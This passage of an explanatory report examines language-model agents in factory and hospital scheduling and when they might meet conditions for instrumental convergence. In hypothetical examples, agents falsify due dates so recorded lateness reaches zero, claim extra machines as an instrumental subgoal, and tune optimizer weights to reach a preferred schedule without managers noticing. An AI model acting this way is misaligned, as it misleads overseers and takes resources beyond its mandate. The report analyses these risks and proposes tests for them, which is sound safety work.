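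*CP-Agent* instead gives the model a general tool for running Python code. Both designs can solve the same scheduling problem, but they differ in what else the agent can do. For the solvers that run inside Python, Szeider blocked the model's code from accessing files and the network. With a general Python tool, the agent's access depends on what the computer running the code can reach. An agent's protections also may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that Codex restricts its own command-line tool, but tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails (fixed rules that block or cap certain actions).

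An agent's action space can change without any change to the model, because a server may offer more tools to a caller with broader credentials and may add tools while the agent is working. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. A server can also pause a call until the user confirms it.

### Three ways to divide the work

The narrowest arrangement uses the model only to translate a request in words into variables, constraints and an objective, and a solver then solves the resulting problem. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues found that current models can mostly formulate such problems, and that the main obstacle is writing code that runs. Their team of agents produced working scripts in 80.6% of cases on the four simpler problems. Its average for all six was well below that, and warehouse problems with tightly linked tasks remained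 hard.

A script that runs but has the wrong objective is harder to catch than one that visibly fails. Suppose the planner asks for all jobs to be done "as promptly as possible", and the model translates this as finishing the last job as early as possible. On one machine, the last job finishes at hour 9 in every order, so all six orders tie. The solver could return A-B-C, with 6 hours of tardiness instead of 4, and correctly report that this order is optimal for the objective it was given. The review agent in Szeider's test system might well approve this schedule, since it checked whether solutions satisfied the constraints but not whether they were the best available.

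When the language model translates a scheduling problem for the solver, its wording determines what the solver optimizes. This affects the first of the five conditions, an objective about outcomes. The translation also determines which parts of the factory the calculation includes, which affects the fourth condition, a predictive model. The solver still chooses among schedules, and none of those schedules gives it money or access.

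In a second arrangement, the model selects the rules that produce schedules, such as "earliest due time first" or "shortest job first", or writes new ones. Grumbach and Görlitz cite May and colleagues (2026), who had language models propose dispatching rules and criticize them using feedback from a simulation. Grumbach and Görlitz themselves had a coding agent add to their scheduler an objective that squares each operation's tardiness and multiplies the result by a priority.

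Squaring each job's tardiness changes the answer to the three-job problem. With equal priorities of 1, B-C-A scores 4² = 16, because A is 4 hours late. B-A-C makes A 2 hours late and C 3 hours late, so it scores 2² + 3² = 13 and becomes the best order, although its total tardiness is 5 hours rather than 4. The squared objective favors spreading the delay over several customers, which a company might want, but someone should make that choice knowingly.

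A rule also stays in force after the conversation that produced it, so the third condition, the horizon, is relevant here. An agent can shape a year of schedules in one afternoon, even if it didn't consider the whole year. If the agent picks rules by their simulated results, it is choosing by predictions, which makes the fourth and fifth conditions relevant too. Grumbach and Görlitz treat approval of a rule separately from approval of the schedules it generates, and add that a company must decide who may change the agent's own authority. The second condition, actions that reach power or resources, is relevant to a rule that lets the agent book extra capacity, but not to a rule about which machine goes first.

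In the broadest arrangement, the model decides which systems to use and what to aim for. If a job is late, it might run the solver, write to the customer, book a machine or conclude that the real problem is the sales team's promises. Here the model could meet all five conditions. It can choose the objective, reach resources through its tools, act on matters beyond the present shift, and compare options by their expected consequences. It may still not meet them all, for example if it never uses its purchasing tool, or uses it without comparing consequences.

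### The second machine

In the original example, the best schedule on one machine is 4 hours late. In a second version, the agent can also borrow an idle machine in the next hall and edit due dates in the company's database.

If the agent borrows the machine and runs A there, all three jobs finish on time. If it instead changes A's due date from hour 5 to hour 9, the schedule remains B-C-A and the recorded tardiness also falls to zero, but A still finishes at hour 9 and reaches the customer 4 hours late.

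The same edit would be correct if the customer had agreed to hour 9. A server that checks only the format of the call can't distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in the customer's answer. The solver will accept either due date because it treats the date as a fact about the customer. An agent that minimizes recorded tardiness would have no reason to prefer borrowing the machine to editing the record, and if borrowing cost anything, it would do better to edit the record.

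Suppose next that the objective is actual lateness and that borrowing is no longer possible. The agent can only permanently claim the second machine, with a one-time penalty equal to 6 hours of lateness. The same three jobs arrive every shift, and the claim saves 4 hours of lateness each time. Its net benefit over n shifts is therefore 4n − 6 hours, which is negative for one shift and positive from the second shift onward.

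The table gives the total penalty in hours of lateness, including the penalty for the claim, for an agent that makes the best available choice.

| Available actions | Looking ahead one shift | Looking ahead ten shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the jobs | 4 | 40 |
| Reorder the jobs or claim the machine | 4 (no claim) | 6 (claim) |

Acquiring the machine becomes the best choice only with both a longer horizon and a wider action space. Extending the horizon alone just adds up lateness over more time. A wider action space doesn't change the plan on its own, because claiming the machine isn't worthwhile for a single shift. The objective has no term for machines, so acquiring one is an instrumental subgoal.

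An agent that works ten shifts but considers each one separately will turn down the claim every time and end up with 40 hours of lateness instead of 6. The decision also depends on how much the agent values later shifts. If each shift counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ between 0 and 1, the total saving over an endless run of shifts is 4 + 4γ + 4γ² + …, or 4/(1 − γ). This exceeds 6 when γ is above 1/3, so an agent that cares half as much about each successive shift would still claim the machine if it expected the work to continue indefinitely.

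As with the rented warehouse earlier, a fixed optimizer could reach the same decision if an analyst added a variable z, equal to 1 if the factory claims the machine and 0 if it doesn't, and minimized 4n(1 − z) + 6z. For two or more shifts, the solver would set z to 1. A good production manager would make the same choice, and it is no more sinister when an agent makes it. But with the solver, the analyst had to think of claiming the machine, choose the figure of 6 and set n. An agent with a booking tool might do all three itself, and it might get the figure wrong. If the next hall needs its machine back in a month, the figure of 6 leaves out the harm to that hall.

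If the objective is recorded lateness, the agent can keep it at zero over any number of shifts just by editing due dates, so it has no use for the second machine. Falsifying records and acquiring resources are different failures, and the first can remove the motive for the second. Taking away the editing tool would protect the records, but it could also restore the incentive to claim the machine.

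### Specified and open-ended requests

An instruction to an agent can specify the means, the measure and the end date, as in "Put these three jobs in the order that minimizes total tardiness on machine 1 this shift, using the due times on file." An open-ended request, such as "Make sure our orders stop running late," names a result and leaves the means, and often the end date, to the agent.

The second instruction leaves unclear whether "late" refers to the database or the customer. It sets no limit on what the agent may spend, mentions no other department, and specifies no last shift. If the agent takes it literally, n has no upper limit and the claim on the second machine is easily worth 6 hours. If the agent assumes it covers only today's orders, n is 1 and the claim is a waste. An open-ended request allows a long horizon, but whether the agent adopts one depends a good deal on how the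 model interprets everyday language.

People have good reasons to make such requests. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Schluntz and Zhang recommend agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps or set a fixed path. They also warn that errors can compound, and say developers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. That maximum limits how long the loop runs, but not how far ahead the agent looks. The agent can claim the second machine with a single tool call, and the benefits arrive during later shifts, when the loop may not be running.

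Assessing the safety of a scheduling agent requires looking at its instructions and its tools together. A precise instruction such as "Minimize recorded tardiness" can still be unsafe, because it rewards falsifying due dates. That instruction is harmless when the agent can only reorder jobs, but becomes a problem once the agent can write to the database. An open-ended request is fairly safe if the agent has only a solver, since it can do little except run the solver again.

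### Could it all be procedure?

A skeptic can accept the arithmetic but deny that it describes real agents. More tools give a system more possible actions, but don't make it predict and compare their results. An agent might book the second machine because its instructions say "if a job will be late, look for spare capacity", or because its training data included many planners who did so. In either case, it would be acting without weighing up future shifts, like a clerk following a checklist.

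Many current systems fit this description, including much of what Ren and colleagues found in industry. Anthropic calls such systems workflows and distinguishes them from agents that direct their own process. *A4PS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that revise planning models and algorithms but coordinate through a workflow based on the standard operating procedure for that job. A written plan, such as the task plan that Codex can update with a special tool, does not show whether a system is a workflow or an agent.

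To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could change only the consequences. If a claim costs 6, an agent that compares outcomes should decline it for one shift and accept it for two. If the cost rises to 10, the agent should decline for two shifts, when it would save only 8, and accept for three. An agent following a checklist that says to look for spare capacity would take the same action each time. The experimenter should also vary the wording, in case the agent is responding to a word like "permanent" rather than to the numbers.

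A better test would make the familiar move the wrong one. For example, the second machine could run at half speed, so that every job takes twice as long there. Moving B would then cause less delay than moving A, even though A is the late job and so the obvious one to move. With B moved, B finishes at hour 6, 2 hours late, and the first machine can complete A at hour 4 and C at hour 6, both on time. Moving A instead would make it finish at hour 8, 3 hours late. An agent that moves B has probably compared the results, or had a solver compare them.

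That last possibility weakens the skeptic's contrast. Suppose an agent is instructed to run the solver with and without each available machine and choose the cheapest result. If it obeys, the agent is following a procedure, but the system as a whole chooses by predicted outcomes. The solver makes the predictions and the choice depends on them, so the system meets the fourth and fifth conditions for machines, whatever happens inside the language model. However, it predicts outcomes only for the options that the procedure lists.

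Researchers can test more directly whether an agent bases its choice on its prediction. In a system like Codex, each call to the model includes the recorded conversation so far, so an experimenter can stop after a tool result, change one number and rerun the next call. If the solver reported that the second machine saves 4 hours per shift, the experimenter could change this to 1 hour, which would delay the first net gain from the second shift to the seventh. An agent that was about to claim the machine for three shifts should now decide against it. If it still claims the machine in run after run, it probably wasn't basing the choice on its prediction, even if its written reasoning features the prediction prominently. The test can miss predictions that the model doesn't write down, and researchers need evidence from inside the model to detect those.

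An agent that passes these tests with machines may not reason the same way about its own spending limit, its access to systems or whether it stays switched on. Factory handbooks and textbooks contain plenty of advice on spare capacity, so a model may have learned to weigh spare capacity well without applying the same comparison to itself. Instrumental convergence arguments depend on the agent doing so. To test this, the experimenter would have to include those options too, price them like the second machine, and see whether the agent still chooses according to the numbers.

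## What do language-model agents do in hospital operations?

Hospitals use a lot of planning software, but most of it makes forecasts or proposals, and staff take the next step. Language-model agents could take some of those steps instead. How much this would change hospital operations depends on which decisions the agents take over, and most of the relevant decisions come up during a single patient's stay.

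### One patient's stay

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, software may estimate her risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone has found her a bed. Although the software only makes a prediction, it can affect who gets the next room. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where the system flagged possible sepsis in an elderly woman who had just arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told her colleague Adam Hart to take the patient to a room immediately.

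The woman with the broken hip now needs a ward bed, an operation, nurses, an implant and eventually a way home. In the table, software "predicts" when it supplies an estimate, "recommends" when it proposes a decision that someone must accept, and "acts" when it changes a record or contacts someone before a person has reviewed the change or message. The entries are possible uses and do not describe any one hospital.

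| Step | Predicts | Recommends | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed assignment | Which beds will be free by evening | A bed on the orthopedic ward | Reserves the bed and calls a porter |
| Operating room | How long the operation will take | A gap on Wednesday morning | Books the gap and notifies the surgical team |
| Staffing | How many patients the ward will have | A roster for the week | Offers an extra shift to an agency nurse |
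| Equipment | Whether the right implant will be in stock | An order | Places the order |
| Discharge | The day she can probably leave | A list of missing tests and papers | Calls a rehabilitation center and books transport |

Most of these cells do not need a language model, since a one-line rule can reserve a bed and a solver can propose a roster. A language model helps when the work is done through text and conversation. For example, a rehabilitation center might reply that it has a place only from Friday, and only if the surgeon confirms that the patient can put weight on the leg. An agent would have to understand that reply, find the surgeon's note and perhaps write to the surgeon.

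The steps also affect one another. If the patient stays until Friday instead of Thursday, the bed forecast for the next patient will be wrong. An agent that handles discharges therefore affects bed assignment even if it has no access to the bed board.

### What deployed systems may do without a person

Forecasting is the most established use. Most US hospitals that answered the national survey described earlier already use predictive AI within their health records, and many of those apply it to scheduling. GE HealthCare's CareIntellect and LeanTaaS's software at University Health are forecasting products of this kind. Cleveland Clinic worked with the data company Palantir on a command center where staff can view and forecast beds, demand, staffing and operating rooms. Carol Pehotsky, a nursing leader in its surgical services, says the added predictability helps when emergency surgeries come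 in. That predictability could mean an earlier operation for the patient with the broken hip, but a person would still have to schedule it.

Other systems produce a complete plan for someone to approve. The main example here is Timpani, a staffing tool used by the hospital group HCA Healthcare.

Agents that carry out workflow steps have the widest permissions. Qventus supplies such agents to OhioHealth and HonorHealth. These agents differ from forecasting tools mostly in that their errors are harder to correct. If a patient is forecast to leave on Thursday but develops a fever that morning, the bed manager can ignore the forecast. If an agent has already booked her transport and assigned her bed to someone else, staff have to find and undo both actions. For this reason, some designers would restrict a hospital agent to a short list of approved tools.

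Agents can also make errors in conversation with patients. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research center, opens with a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. In one scene, an "AI nurse" on a screen is supposed to make a patient's discharge easier. The software cannot parse his accent, he does not understand how to follow up with his specialists, and he throws a shoe at the screen. The software fails at the conversation before planning becomes relevant, and the human nurse has to finish the job.

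Independent evaluations of these operational tools are hard to find. Wells and Park conclude that there is little independent evidence that AI tools in nursing work as promised, and that nobody has clearly established who is responsible when they fail. According to Scientific American, later evaluations found that the sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of health records, was less accurate than its marketing had claimed, which is a reason for caution about vendors' own figures. Bed and staffing tools are harder to test than the sepsis model, which outside researchers could check against a diagnosis. A hospital that adopts a bed or staffing tool often changes its procedures at the same time, so a shorter average stay could result from either.

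### The dispute over Timpani

HCA developed the nurse-scheduling software Timpani with Palantir. Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules* described it in 2023. The software combines forecasts of patient numbers with a profile of each nurse's possible roles and preferred working times, then generates a schedule for a manager to review. By this description, Timpani is closer to a fixed optimizer that takes in a forecast than to a language-model agent.

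HCA managers said at a Palantir customer event that the tool had cut the time needed to create schedules from 10–20 hours a month to one hour. HCA Healthcare also reports that Timpani, which it launched at nine sites in 2023, has saved nursing leaders hundreds of hours. These are the company's own figures for managers' time, which can fall even if wards don't have enough nurses.

By November 2026 more than 130 HCA hospitals were using Timpani, according to the company. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Mexican newspaper article on Wells and Park's findings, lists the main allegations from some nurses. They said Timpani had made them work six shifts in a row, ignored their requests for days off and, in one case, left an intensive care shift severely understaffed.

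These accounts come from a small sample. Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states, and later a workshop with about 60. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, a union that has criticized how hospitals use AI. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how common such experiences are. HCA replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable way to measure the tool's impact, which is a fair objection to claims about frequency but does not address the individual cases.

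In December 2026 HCA nurses protested in Tampa, where Palantir has an office. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) cites a union survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani. The survey linked the software to understaffed shifts and to shifts without the right mix of skills. Such a survey can record what nurses have experienced, but it can't establish that the software caused it. Amanda Hollingshead, who works in an emergency department in Sarasota, said that her department now starts the day with fewer staff, and that the software creates partial shifts for agency nurses when the department does not need them, leaving gaps in the busy hours. She also reported longer waits and delays to laboratory tests and medication. Palantir did not comment on the protest, but it had earlier called the union's claims baseless and said its software gets patients into beds sooner and prevents deaths.

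National Nurses United and HCA also disagree about who makes staffing decisions. The union says that Timpani removes local managers from these decisions. HCA told Cardinal & Pine, a North Carolina news outlet, that nurses helped create the tool and that it "does not independently make scheduling decisions or use patient data." The union also treats Timpani and an application named HCA Inspire as the same product, while HCA says they are separate.

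Both accounts of the manager's role could be partly true. A manager may have the right to change a schedule but little time to do so. In a hypothetical unit of 40 nurses who each work 12 shifts a month, a manager with one hour to review the monthly schedule would have seven and a half seconds for each of its 480 assignments. The manager would presumably look only for obvious problems, and might miss a nurse's sixth shift in a row in a list sorted by day. Wells and Park's fictional nurse spends a week looking for someone with the authority to override the system.

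If the allegations are accurate, the cause may be ordinary. A scheduling program might assign 10 penalty points to an unfilled shift and 1 to a refused request for a day off. It would then refuse up to nine requests to fill one shift. It would also assign someone six shifts in a row unless a rule or penalty had been added against it. Hollingshead's complaint could have a different explanation. A schedule that closely follows the hourly forecast leaves few spare staff to help when the forecast is wrong. These are illustrations, not a description of Timpani's formula.

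Neither mechanism involves planning beyond the current schedule or requires the software to represent itself or seek anything for itself. A program can therefore cause serious harm in a hospital while failing most of the five conditions for instrumental convergence. HCA introduced Timpani at different hospitals at different times, so a researcher with its records could settle much of the dispute by comparing changes in staffing, overtime and waiting times after each launch with changes over the same period at hospitals that did not yet have the software. The records should also show how often managers changed the proposed schedules.

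### A simulated hospital with learned policies

It is easier to examine how priorities enter such software in published research, where the formulas are open. *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization* (Zhang, Hadfi and Ito, 2026) gives each department of a simulated hospital its own agent. These agents are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, like the dispatching policies described earlier, and not language models. The paper mentions language models only in its plans for future work, as a way to simulate how clinicians reason under stress.

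Each agent receives five numbers about its department, including the share of occupied beds and the length of the queue. It then chooses how much to speed up discharges (0, 5, 10 or 15%), which represents calling in extra staff, and what share of incoming patients to admit (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), giving 20 possible actions. Agents in connected departments also exchange a running average of their recent choices, so that a medical ward has some warning when the emergency department comes under pressure.

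During training, an agent loses one point of reward for every patient in its queue. It loses more if over 85% of its beds are full or if it spends on extra staff. It also loses points for speeding up discharges, because patients may be sent away too early. The reward also depends on how neighboring departments are doing and whether delay is rising across the hospital.

For a speed-up of α, the penalty for the risk of early discharge is 1.5(e^(2α) − 1), which is about 0.52 points at the maximum speed-up of 15%. One person in the queue therefore counts roughly twice as much as the added risk to everyone the department discharges at that speed. The number 1.5 reflects someone's judgment about this trade-off, which may or may not be sensible, and a hospital that adopted the system would also adopt that judgment.

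The simulation draws its arrival rates, lengths of stay and transfers from about 60,000 real admissions in MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. It takes in no live data, so it is not a digital twin. Zhang and colleagues raised demand by 25% and simulated 4,000 hours of hospital operations. A trained policy gives each action a probability, and they tested both always taking the most probable action and drawing an action at random according to the probabilities.

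| Policy | Total patient delay, in hours |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 117,478 |
| Simple threshold rules | 43,149 |
| Separate agents, most probable action | 463,039 |
| Separate agents, random draw | 2,790 |
| Cooperating agents, most probable action | 3,974 |
| Cooperating agents, random draw | 2,081 |

The cooperating agents cut delay 56-fold compared with a hospital that does nothing about a surge, but separate agents did almost as well when they drew their actions at random. The clearest advantage of cooperation is that the system did not collapse when the randomness was removed. The messages between departments contributed little on their own. Without them, average delay rose from 2,835 to 3,025 hours, which is well within the variation between runs.

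Control over admissions mattered far more. When Zhang and colleagues disabled it, delay rose to 226,231 hours, nearly twice the delay with no intervention. The published reward has no penalty for keeping patients out, and the results do not include how many patients each policy admitted. Some of the improvement may therefore come from not counting patients who are still waiting to be admitted. This would be similar to the scheduling agent removing lateness by editing due dates, although the hospital agents would have learned to keep patients out from the reward, without having to predict anything about the wider world.

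The safety results are also difficult to interpret. Only 0.21% of simulated patients left intensive care prematurely, compared with 2.6% in the historical records. But the paper defines premature discharge in two ways, first as leaving intensive care without passing through a required step-down ward and later as leaving before the average length of stay. A guardrail blocked transfers that had no clinical precedent, yet the premature discharge rate was slightly lower without it, at 0.19%. Clinicians have not yet tested the policy on a ward.

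### Language models that set the priorities

Patients, doctors and managers find it hard to say exactly how much an hour of waiting matters compared with an hour of overtime, and their answers may change with the state of the clinic. Some researchers have therefore asked language models to play these people and supply such numbers. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested whether the models' numbers are reliable enough to use in an optimizer.

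Boresta and colleagues' first experiment concerned an outpatient clinic. Three agents represented patient intake, the doctor and the scheduler. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime from 1 to 9. Dividing each rating by the sum of the three gives weights that add up to 1. All three agents ran on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Boresta and colleagues wrote ten descriptions of a clinic and altered each one to create a version with longer waits and a version in which the clinic was running late. They also asked for ratings without any description. They collected 20 answers per agent and version, 2,400 in total.

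The initial ratings were reasonable. The agents rated waiting 0.6 points higher on average when the description mentioned longer waits, and overtime 2.5 points higher when the clinic was running late. The roles also differed as expected, with each agent giving more weight to its own role's main concern than the other two agents gave it on average. This difference was clearly positive in all 12 comparisons, which covered three agents in four conditions.

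The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one version they saw only each other's scores, and in another they also exchanged reasons and objections. The prompts told them to stay faithful to their roles and "not move merely to create consensus." When they saw only scores, just three of the 12 comparisons were still clearly positive afterward, and six had reversed, meaning that an agent gave less weight to its own concern than the others did. When they also exchanged arguments, one was clearly positive and three had reversed. The response to a clinic running late also shrank, from 2.5 points to about 1.0 with scores alone and 1.3 with arguments.

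The agents did not reliably agree more after discussion, so they had not simply compromised. When the clinic was running late, their weights were about twice as far apart after discussion as before. They also responded more to each other than to the clinic. In the last two rounds, about 96% of valid arguments cited another agent's argument, while fewer than one in ten of the arguments about clinics with long waits mentioned the waiting time. A formula that moved each agent's scores 35% of the way toward the group average in every round necessarily kept all 12 role differences, because this kind of averaging brings scores closer together without changing their order. A hospital that wants a compromise can therefore get one by averaging scores this way, with less risk of losing the patients' point of view.

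The second experiment tested for preferences using choices instead of ratings. An emergency department could open a separate unit for minor injuries for between 21 and 84 hours a week. Longer opening hours shorten waits but require more staff. Agents representing patients, physicians and operations saw every pair of plans from a set of 11, in both orders, and chose one plan each time. An agent that preferred the same plan whichever came first would pick the first option half the time.

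On pairs reserved for testing, agents running on a model with 9 billion parameters picked the first option roughly 85 to 90% of the time. For these agents, a rule that always predicted "first option" was as accurate as a predictive model that also used the waits and opening hours. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the patient and physician agents each picked the first option 82% of the time, and the operations agent 69%. Information about the plans improved predictions for only two of the six combinations of model and role, the patient and operations agents on the larger model.

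Boresta and colleagues also included pairs in which one plan had both shorter waits and shorter opening hours. The smaller model chose the worse plan in 6 of 30 cases, each time when the better plan came second. The larger model always chose the better plan in these pairs, but the order of the plans still affected its choices when it had to trade one benefit against another, which is when a hospital would want its help.

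The models were fairly small, and the researchers had switched off their step-by-step reasoning for the choices between plans. Larger models may be more consistent. No one compared the agents' answers with those of real patients or doctors, so even a perfectly stable set of weights could have been wrong. Still, a hospital could run the same checks on any model before using its weights, and reversing the order of two options takes almost no effort.

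### Why setting the weights does more than solving

The solver in the clinic experiment had to fit seven patients into a 300-minute session. The 120 possible schedules gave only five combinations of waiting, idle time and overtime worth considering. Every other schedule either duplicated one of these five or was worse than one of them on at least one measure and better on none. The solver picked the schedule with the lowest weighted score, in which total waiting is divided by 120 minutes and idle time and overtime by 60 minutes each. The next table compares two of the five, using the average weights the agents gave after exchanging arguments. Times are in minutes.

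| Waiting | Idle time | Overtime | Score with weights for long waits | Score with weights for running late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 25 | 16 | **0.257** | 0.263 |
| 50 | 15 | 6 | 0.284 | **0.255** |

The patients, doctor and constraints are the same in both columns, and the solver's answer is optimal for each set of weights, but patients wait more than twice as long in total under the second set. The first set treats one minute of overtime as equal to about 1.3 minutes of waiting, and the second as equal to about 2.1. The solver only optimizes for the weights it is given, so whoever sets them decides how much waiting to accept to avoid a minute of overtime, and patients and staff would argue about that decision.

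The choice between discussion and mechanical averaging could change the schedule. For clinics in their normal state, the agents' initial weights led to 86 minutes of waiting and no idle time or overtime. Mechanical averaging left waiting at 86 minutes, while either kind of discussion cut it to 23 minutes but added 25 minutes of idle time and 16 of overtime. A programmer who chose one of these procedures for technical reasons would also be deciding, probably without knowing it, whether to save the patients' time or the doctor's.

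Boresta and colleagues tried to protect decisions against unreliable weights with a robust model, which chooses the option with the best worst-case score across a range of plausible weights. They compared it with a mean-weight model, which uses the average of the agents' weights. The two models chose different schedules in 10 of 16 outpatient comparisons and different plans in 5 of 6 emergency comparisons. In the running-late case in the table, the robust model switched back to the first schedule, which made the score at the average weights 3.2% worse but improved the worst-case score by 4.4%.

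These frequent differences suggest that a single set of average weights hides a lot of uncertainty, but they don't establish that the robust choice is better for patients. For two of the agents on the smaller model, the plausible weight on waiting ranged from none to all of the total. The robust model picked the same plan for both because their answers gave no information about their preferences. The figure of 5 in 6 also depends on what the robust model is compared with. For the larger model, weights fitted directly to the agents' choices led to the same plan as the robust model for all three roles.

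In the clinic experiment, the agents rated the three criteria without seeing any schedules, so they could not have picked weights to get a particular result. A language-model agent with tool access to the solver could try some weights, look at the schedule and adjust them until it got the result it wanted. For example, if it started from the running-late weights, lowering the weight on waiting from about 0.41 to 0.35 and raising the weight on overtime from about 0.42 to 0.47 would make the solver switch to a schedule with 72 minutes of waiting and no overtime. A manager who checked the solver's output would find a correct, optimal schedule and no sign that the agent had picked the result before the priorities.

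Such an agent would choose by outcomes that the solver predicts. Weights can also affect where resources go. In the emergency department, the optimizer's plan opens the minor injuries unit for 48 hours a week when the weight on waiting is 0.64, and for 74 hours when it is 0.83. An agent representing the patients could therefore gain 26 staffed hours a week by raising that weight, without placing an order or asking for a larger budget. Boresta and colleagues did not test whether an agent would use its weights in this way, because their agents never saw what the optimizer did with the weights.

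## What do language-model agents do in factory scheduling?

Researchers have given language models more of the decision-making in factory studies than in the clinic experiment, with tasks ranging from writing the optimization program to moving parts between machines. The main studies used benchmark problems, synthetic data or simulated factories, so they show what agents can do in tests but provide little evidence of how well they would perform in a working plant.

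### Writing the scheduling program

Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on six constraint-programming problems. One involved a bottling line that needs cleaning between flavors, another involved an injection-molding plant where three operators serve eight machines, and three came from an automated warehouse cell. The models had one attempt and received no hints about variables or constraints. A model's script counted as correct if it ran without errors and reached the same objective value as the researchers' own program.

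The 59.3% success rate mentioned earlier came from a team of two agents. One wrote the mathematical formulation, and the other looked up the solver's documentation and wrote the code. A single agent that did both tasks with the same documentation succeeded 33.3% of the time, still more than twice the rate of a direct request.

To find out why the other scripts had failed, the researchers corrected only the coding errors and reran them. On the four simpler problems, 97.2% of the formulations then gave the right answer. Across all six problems, each agent design produced correct formulations 77.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the direct request, so the second agent helped almost entirely by using the solver's commands properly. Most of the coding errors were misuses of real commands, and only about one in four involved a command the model had made up.

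Even after the corrections, only 44.4% of the formulations were right for one of the two most complex warehouse problems and 14.8% for the other, which has two vehicles, two picking robots and a small buffer. The solver could not prove that the researchers' own answer to the second problem was optimal. A correct formulation that led to a slower search would therefore also have counted as a failure, so 14.8% may slightly understate the share that were correct.

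Most failures were easy to notice. Of the 104 incorrect scripts, 89 stopped with an error message or produced unusable output. But fixing the code made some failures harder to see. Seven of the corrected scripts ran normally and returned feasible schedules, but six of these schedules took 2 to 8% longer than the reference and one took twice as long. As Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues point out, a planner in a real factory has no reference answer to compare with.

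The scoring could also miss a faulty model, because each problem had only one set of data. Suppose the material for job C in the three-job example arrives at hour 3. The best order is B-C-A, which starts C at hour 3 anyway, so a script that ignored the arrival time would still find the right schedule, with 4 hours of tardiness, and pass. If the material came at hour 5 instead, the same script would still start C at hour 3, before the material arrived.

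### Changing an existing plan

A factory must change its scheduling program when its objectives or constraints change. According to Li and colleagues, this is often slow because production managers, modeling engineers and algorithm developers have to coordinate. Their system, A4PS, gives language-model agents specialist planning knowledge and has them imitate these experts' reasoning. On a dataset drawn from classical cases and from manufacturing researchers, they report that it did substantially better than plain language models at building models, getting close to the right answer, and writing code that runs. This is good evidence that specialist knowledge helps a language model, but a comparison with the experts themselves would be more useful to a factory deciding whether to rely on A4PS.

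Grumbach and Görlitz set their agent a smaller task and checked the results more strictly. Their synthetic factory had four machines and six jobs of two operations each. GPT-6 Astra received eight requests, such as adding a machine outage or putting cost ahead of speed, and handled each one three times, starting a fresh conversation each time. A separate program inspected the saved model, the schedule and the record of the agent's actions. All 24 sessions passed, with a median time of 44.5 seconds.

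Several requests made the schedule longer, as they should have. Taking one machine out of service for the first 40 minutes delayed the finish from minute 80 to minute 105. Prioritizing production cost reduced it from 30 units to 12 but delayed the finish to minute 150. The test therefore measured whether the agent made the requested change and left everything else unchanged. APEX's own search, which produced the schedules, took about 17 milliseconds per session.

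One of the eight requests shows how an agent can pass this test without helping a planner much. The request moved the due time of one operation forward to minute 40 and raised its priority to five, but kept overall finishing time as the objective, so the new due time and priority gave the scheduler no reason to move the operation forward. The plan's weighted lateness was 12,000 seconds, which is five times 40 minutes, so the operation apparently finished at minute 80, the end of the plan. The agent did exactly what the request specified, but a planner who raises an operation's priority presumably wants it done sooner.

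Grumbach and Görlitz distinguish between "operating a tool, improving a simulated schedule and supporting an industrial planner", and their agent study is about the first. They knew the requests when they prepared the agent's guidance, excluded cases in which the agent would have to ask for clarification, and did not compare its speed with a person's. They also work for the company that makes APEX, although the automatic checks leave less room for generous judgments than ratings by the developers would.

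In a second experiment, the agent had to add a feature that APEX lacked. One task was to add the squared-tardiness objective discussed earlier. The other was to add a rule that limits how unevenly a schedule spreads "exposure", an invented measure of strain, across workplaces. Six of the seven attempts produced a finished program, three for each task, and all six programs passed checks that the agent had not seen. The seventh attempt ran out of time. In one small example, the new rule reduced the difference in exposure from four points to zero but lengthened the schedule from 3 seconds to 4. A factory's managers would have to decide whether the more even exposure is worth the longer schedule.

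### Writing the schedule itself

With APEX, a numerical program still chooses the order of the jobs. In *DScheLLM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to do without such a program for small disruptions. They trained a Huawei language model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 disrupted schedules, using an exact solver to produce the original schedules and the answers for simple cases. The model writes out the revised schedule itself if one thing changes, such as a job's processing time. If several things change at once, it is meant to write an updated description of the problem and pass it to a solver.

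The test problem was FT06, a benchmark from 1963 with six jobs and six machines. Over 30 cases with a single disruption, the model's revised schedule was feasible, meaning a shop could carry it out as written, in 22 and optimal in 14. The model did worse than the exact solver that had supplied its training data, which finds an optimal schedule for a problem of this size. Unlike the solver, the model can start from a disruption described in words.

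DScheLLM also often failed to use the solver when it needed to. When it could choose its method, it correctly wrote the schedule itself in every case with one disruption. But it chose the slower, solver-based method in only ten of the 30 cases with several disruptions, which were the cases the researchers had built that method for.

When the researchers had the model prepare problems for the solver, every output was in a format the solver could read, though a readable description can still contain a wrong processing time.

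A factory could address part of this problem with a short program that checks whether a schedule uses a machine twice at the same time or runs a job's operations in the wrong order, and sends any faulty schedule to the solver. In the 30 simple cases, this would have caught the eight infeasible schedules. It would have missed another eight that were feasible but longer than necessary, because detecting those requires searching for a better schedule. It may therefore be simpler to have the solver produce every schedule and use the language model only to read the disruption.

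### Rewriting the rules while production runs

A solver or a language model may also be too slow. Cao, Yuan and Liu (2026) argue in *Harmonizing Real-Time Constraints and Long-Horizon Reasoning* that a high-speed production line needs each dispatching decision within milliseconds, while a large language model takes seconds or longer. In their system, RACE-Sched, a short Python rule picks the next job and machine while the language model works on a better rule in the background.

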